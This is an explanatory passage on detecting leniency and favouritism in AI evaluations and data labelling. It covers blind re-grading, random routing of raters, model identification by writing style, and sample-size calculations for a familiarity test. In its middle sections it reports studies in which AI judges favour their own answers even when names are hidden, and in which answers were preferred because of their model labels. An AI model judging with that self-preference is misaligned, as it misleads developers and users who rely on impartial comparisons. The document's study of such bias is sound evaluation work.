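Evaluators can follow a plan exactly and still grade the results too leniently. To detect this, a second team could grade a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the first team's grades.

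Some disagreement is normal. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals comparing work by AI models and human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The direction of the disagreements is therefore more informative than their number. Suppose two teams grade 200 transcripts and disagree on 30. If neither team is more lenient overall, the first should give the more lenient grade in about 15 of those cases. If it does so in 24, chance is a poor explanation, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 700 such comparisons.

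The first team may still be right, since the second could be too harsh. The organiser can check by giving the second team samples from several evaluators. If the second team is harsher than all of them by a similar amount, its own standards probably explain the difference. But if one evaluator stands out as milder, particularly with a developer it knows well, that evaluator's work deserves a closer look.

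Re-scoring cannot reveal a failure that the first team's tests never triggered. To find one, the second team has to run some tests itself, so the developer must give it access too. Brundage and colleagues include several independently selected teams only in the highest of their four levels of assurance, which they consider infeasible today. But repeating a few tests requires much less than auditing the whole company twice.

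### Blinding and random routing for labellers

Blinding is more practical in labelling than in most outside evaluations, because a rater can compare two chatbot answers without knowing whose models produced them. An evaluator working in Anthropic's offices will know whose model is under test.

The experts who ranked AI-written research surveys for *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) saw the full documents without system names or file identifiers that could reveal them. The researchers labelled the documents A, B and C and changed which system had which letter from topic to topic, so an expert who recognised a system in one topic could not rely on the letter to identify it in others. The experts received neither the key nor any automatic scores until they had submitted their decisions.

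*A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes removing a model's characteristic formatting where possible and shuffling the answers separately for each AI judge. The shuffling prevents a model from gaining an advantage by always having its answer first.

A vendor can hide both the model's name and the client's from raters. Raters who do not know who is paying have no particular client to please, although the instructions may reveal who the client is.

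Random routing means drawing lots to decide which rater gets each item. If a project manager chooses instead, the client's closest comparisons could go to raters known to like its style. The draw may have to be limited to raters with the right expertise, such as doctors for medical questions. Vendors handle thousands of items, which is enough to detect a manipulated draw.

Client staff should also stay out of individual grading when the client wants an impartial comparison. They could explain the task beforehand and answer questions in a log that all the raters can read. If they accept or reject individual judgements, raters will have a reason to guess what the client wants. The client could still correct a misunderstanding by changing the instructions for everyone before the next batch. These limits make less sense for training data meant to reflect the client's taste.

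### When style gives the model away

Graders can sometimes identify a model even when its name has been removed. In the GDPval study, Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but left the work unchanged, and they acknowledge that graders could still have guessed which model produced it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who knew that OpenAI ran the study could have tried to favour its models. Claude Opus 4.1 still came first, which suggests that any such favouritism was too weak to decide the ranking.

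Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. This does not prevent voters from recognising a model by its style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a trained classifier could tell with high accuracy which model had written a text, even when the researchers controlled for length and format. Shuffling the words made little difference to the classifier's accuracy.

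Rewriting the answers hides more about which model wrote them. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of seven models had written passages about financial risk. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Version of the passage | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
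| Paraphrased by another model | 53.1% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

But the protection may not last. When Armstrong trained another classifier on examples of the rewritten passages, it identified the source more than 99% of the time. People may be worse at this than classifiers, but a rater who has spent months learning a client's style could learn to recognise it even after rewriting. Rewriting can also introduce errors, and it removes the tone and clarity that a client may want raters to judge. It works better for comparing facts than for comparing how pleasant two chatbots are.

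AI judges can favour their own answers even when the models' names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, eight AI judges ranked answers to the same 200 questions with and without the names. Their preference for their own answers persisted when the names were hidden. Showing the names slightly reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically significant for only one judge. The judges were probably responding to style, formatting or ways of reasoning.

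The grading instructions in *WorkFactory* (2026) tell an AI judge never to infer a model's identity from style or filenames. A judge that follows them could still prefer its own style.

Hiding names is still worthwhile because it is easy and names sometimes matter a lot. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) put false names on answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Gemini's preference for content labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%. The two studies used different questions and models, so they do not show how much names matter in general.

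### A direct test of familiarity

Labelling companies could measure relational capture by giving the same items to raters who know the client and raters who don't. Each item would pair an answer from the client's model with one from a competitor's. If the raters who know the client choose its answers more often, familiarity may have biased them.

Assigning the items at random makes it unlikely that one group gets easier ones, but the raters could still differ because people who like a client's style may be more likely to stay on its projects. A better test would randomly assign half of a group of new raters to work for the client for a month, with normal contact with its staff, and the other half to work for someone else. Both halves would then judge the same items.

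The vendor should choose pairs of answers that are close in quality, where a small bias is most likely to show. Suppose raters who do not know the client choose its answer 50% of the time, and the test needs to detect a rise to 53%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real difference, and an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

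*n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 4,360.

The two 0.5s are the shares of raters choosing each answer, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power. The gap is squared, so detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many judgements.

Judgements by the same rater are not fully independent, because a rater who likes long answers will tend to favour them across items. The organiser therefore multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of items per rater and *r* measures how alike one rater's judgements are. If *r* is 0.02 and each rater judges 100 items, each group needs about 13,000 judgements. If each rater judges only 20, about 6,000 are enough, although the vendor then needs about 300 raters per group instead of 130. Recruiting more raters is therefore better than giving each of them more work.

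A gap would not prove bias, since raters who know the client might understand the task better. The vendor could check by including items in which the client's answer contains a definite mistake. If the raters who know the client still choose that answer more often, better understanding is an unlikely explanation. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest hiding simulated cases with known answers in evaluators' routine work.

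The vendor could also show the models' names to half of each group, to test whether blinding reduces the bias. But detecting a 3-point difference between the gap with names shown and the gap with names hidden would take about 8,720 judgements in each of four groups, before allowing for clustering by rater. The total is four times that of the basic test.

Short items would make the test affordable by reducing the hours raters work. Comparisons in the GDPval study took over an hour each on average, so the 8,720 needed for both groups in the basic test would take more than 8,720 hours. If raters needed three minutes to compare two short chatbot answers, the same number would take 436 hours.

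There are far too few evaluation reports for a comparable test, so labelling is the place to start. By the same formula, comparing 40 reports by evaluators who knew the developer with 40 by evaluators who did not would reliably detect only gaps of about 31 percentage points or more in the rate of favourable verdicts. A labelling vendor might not want to publish an embarrassing result, but the developers who buy its labels have good reason to ask for the test, because biased raters would mislead them about their own models.
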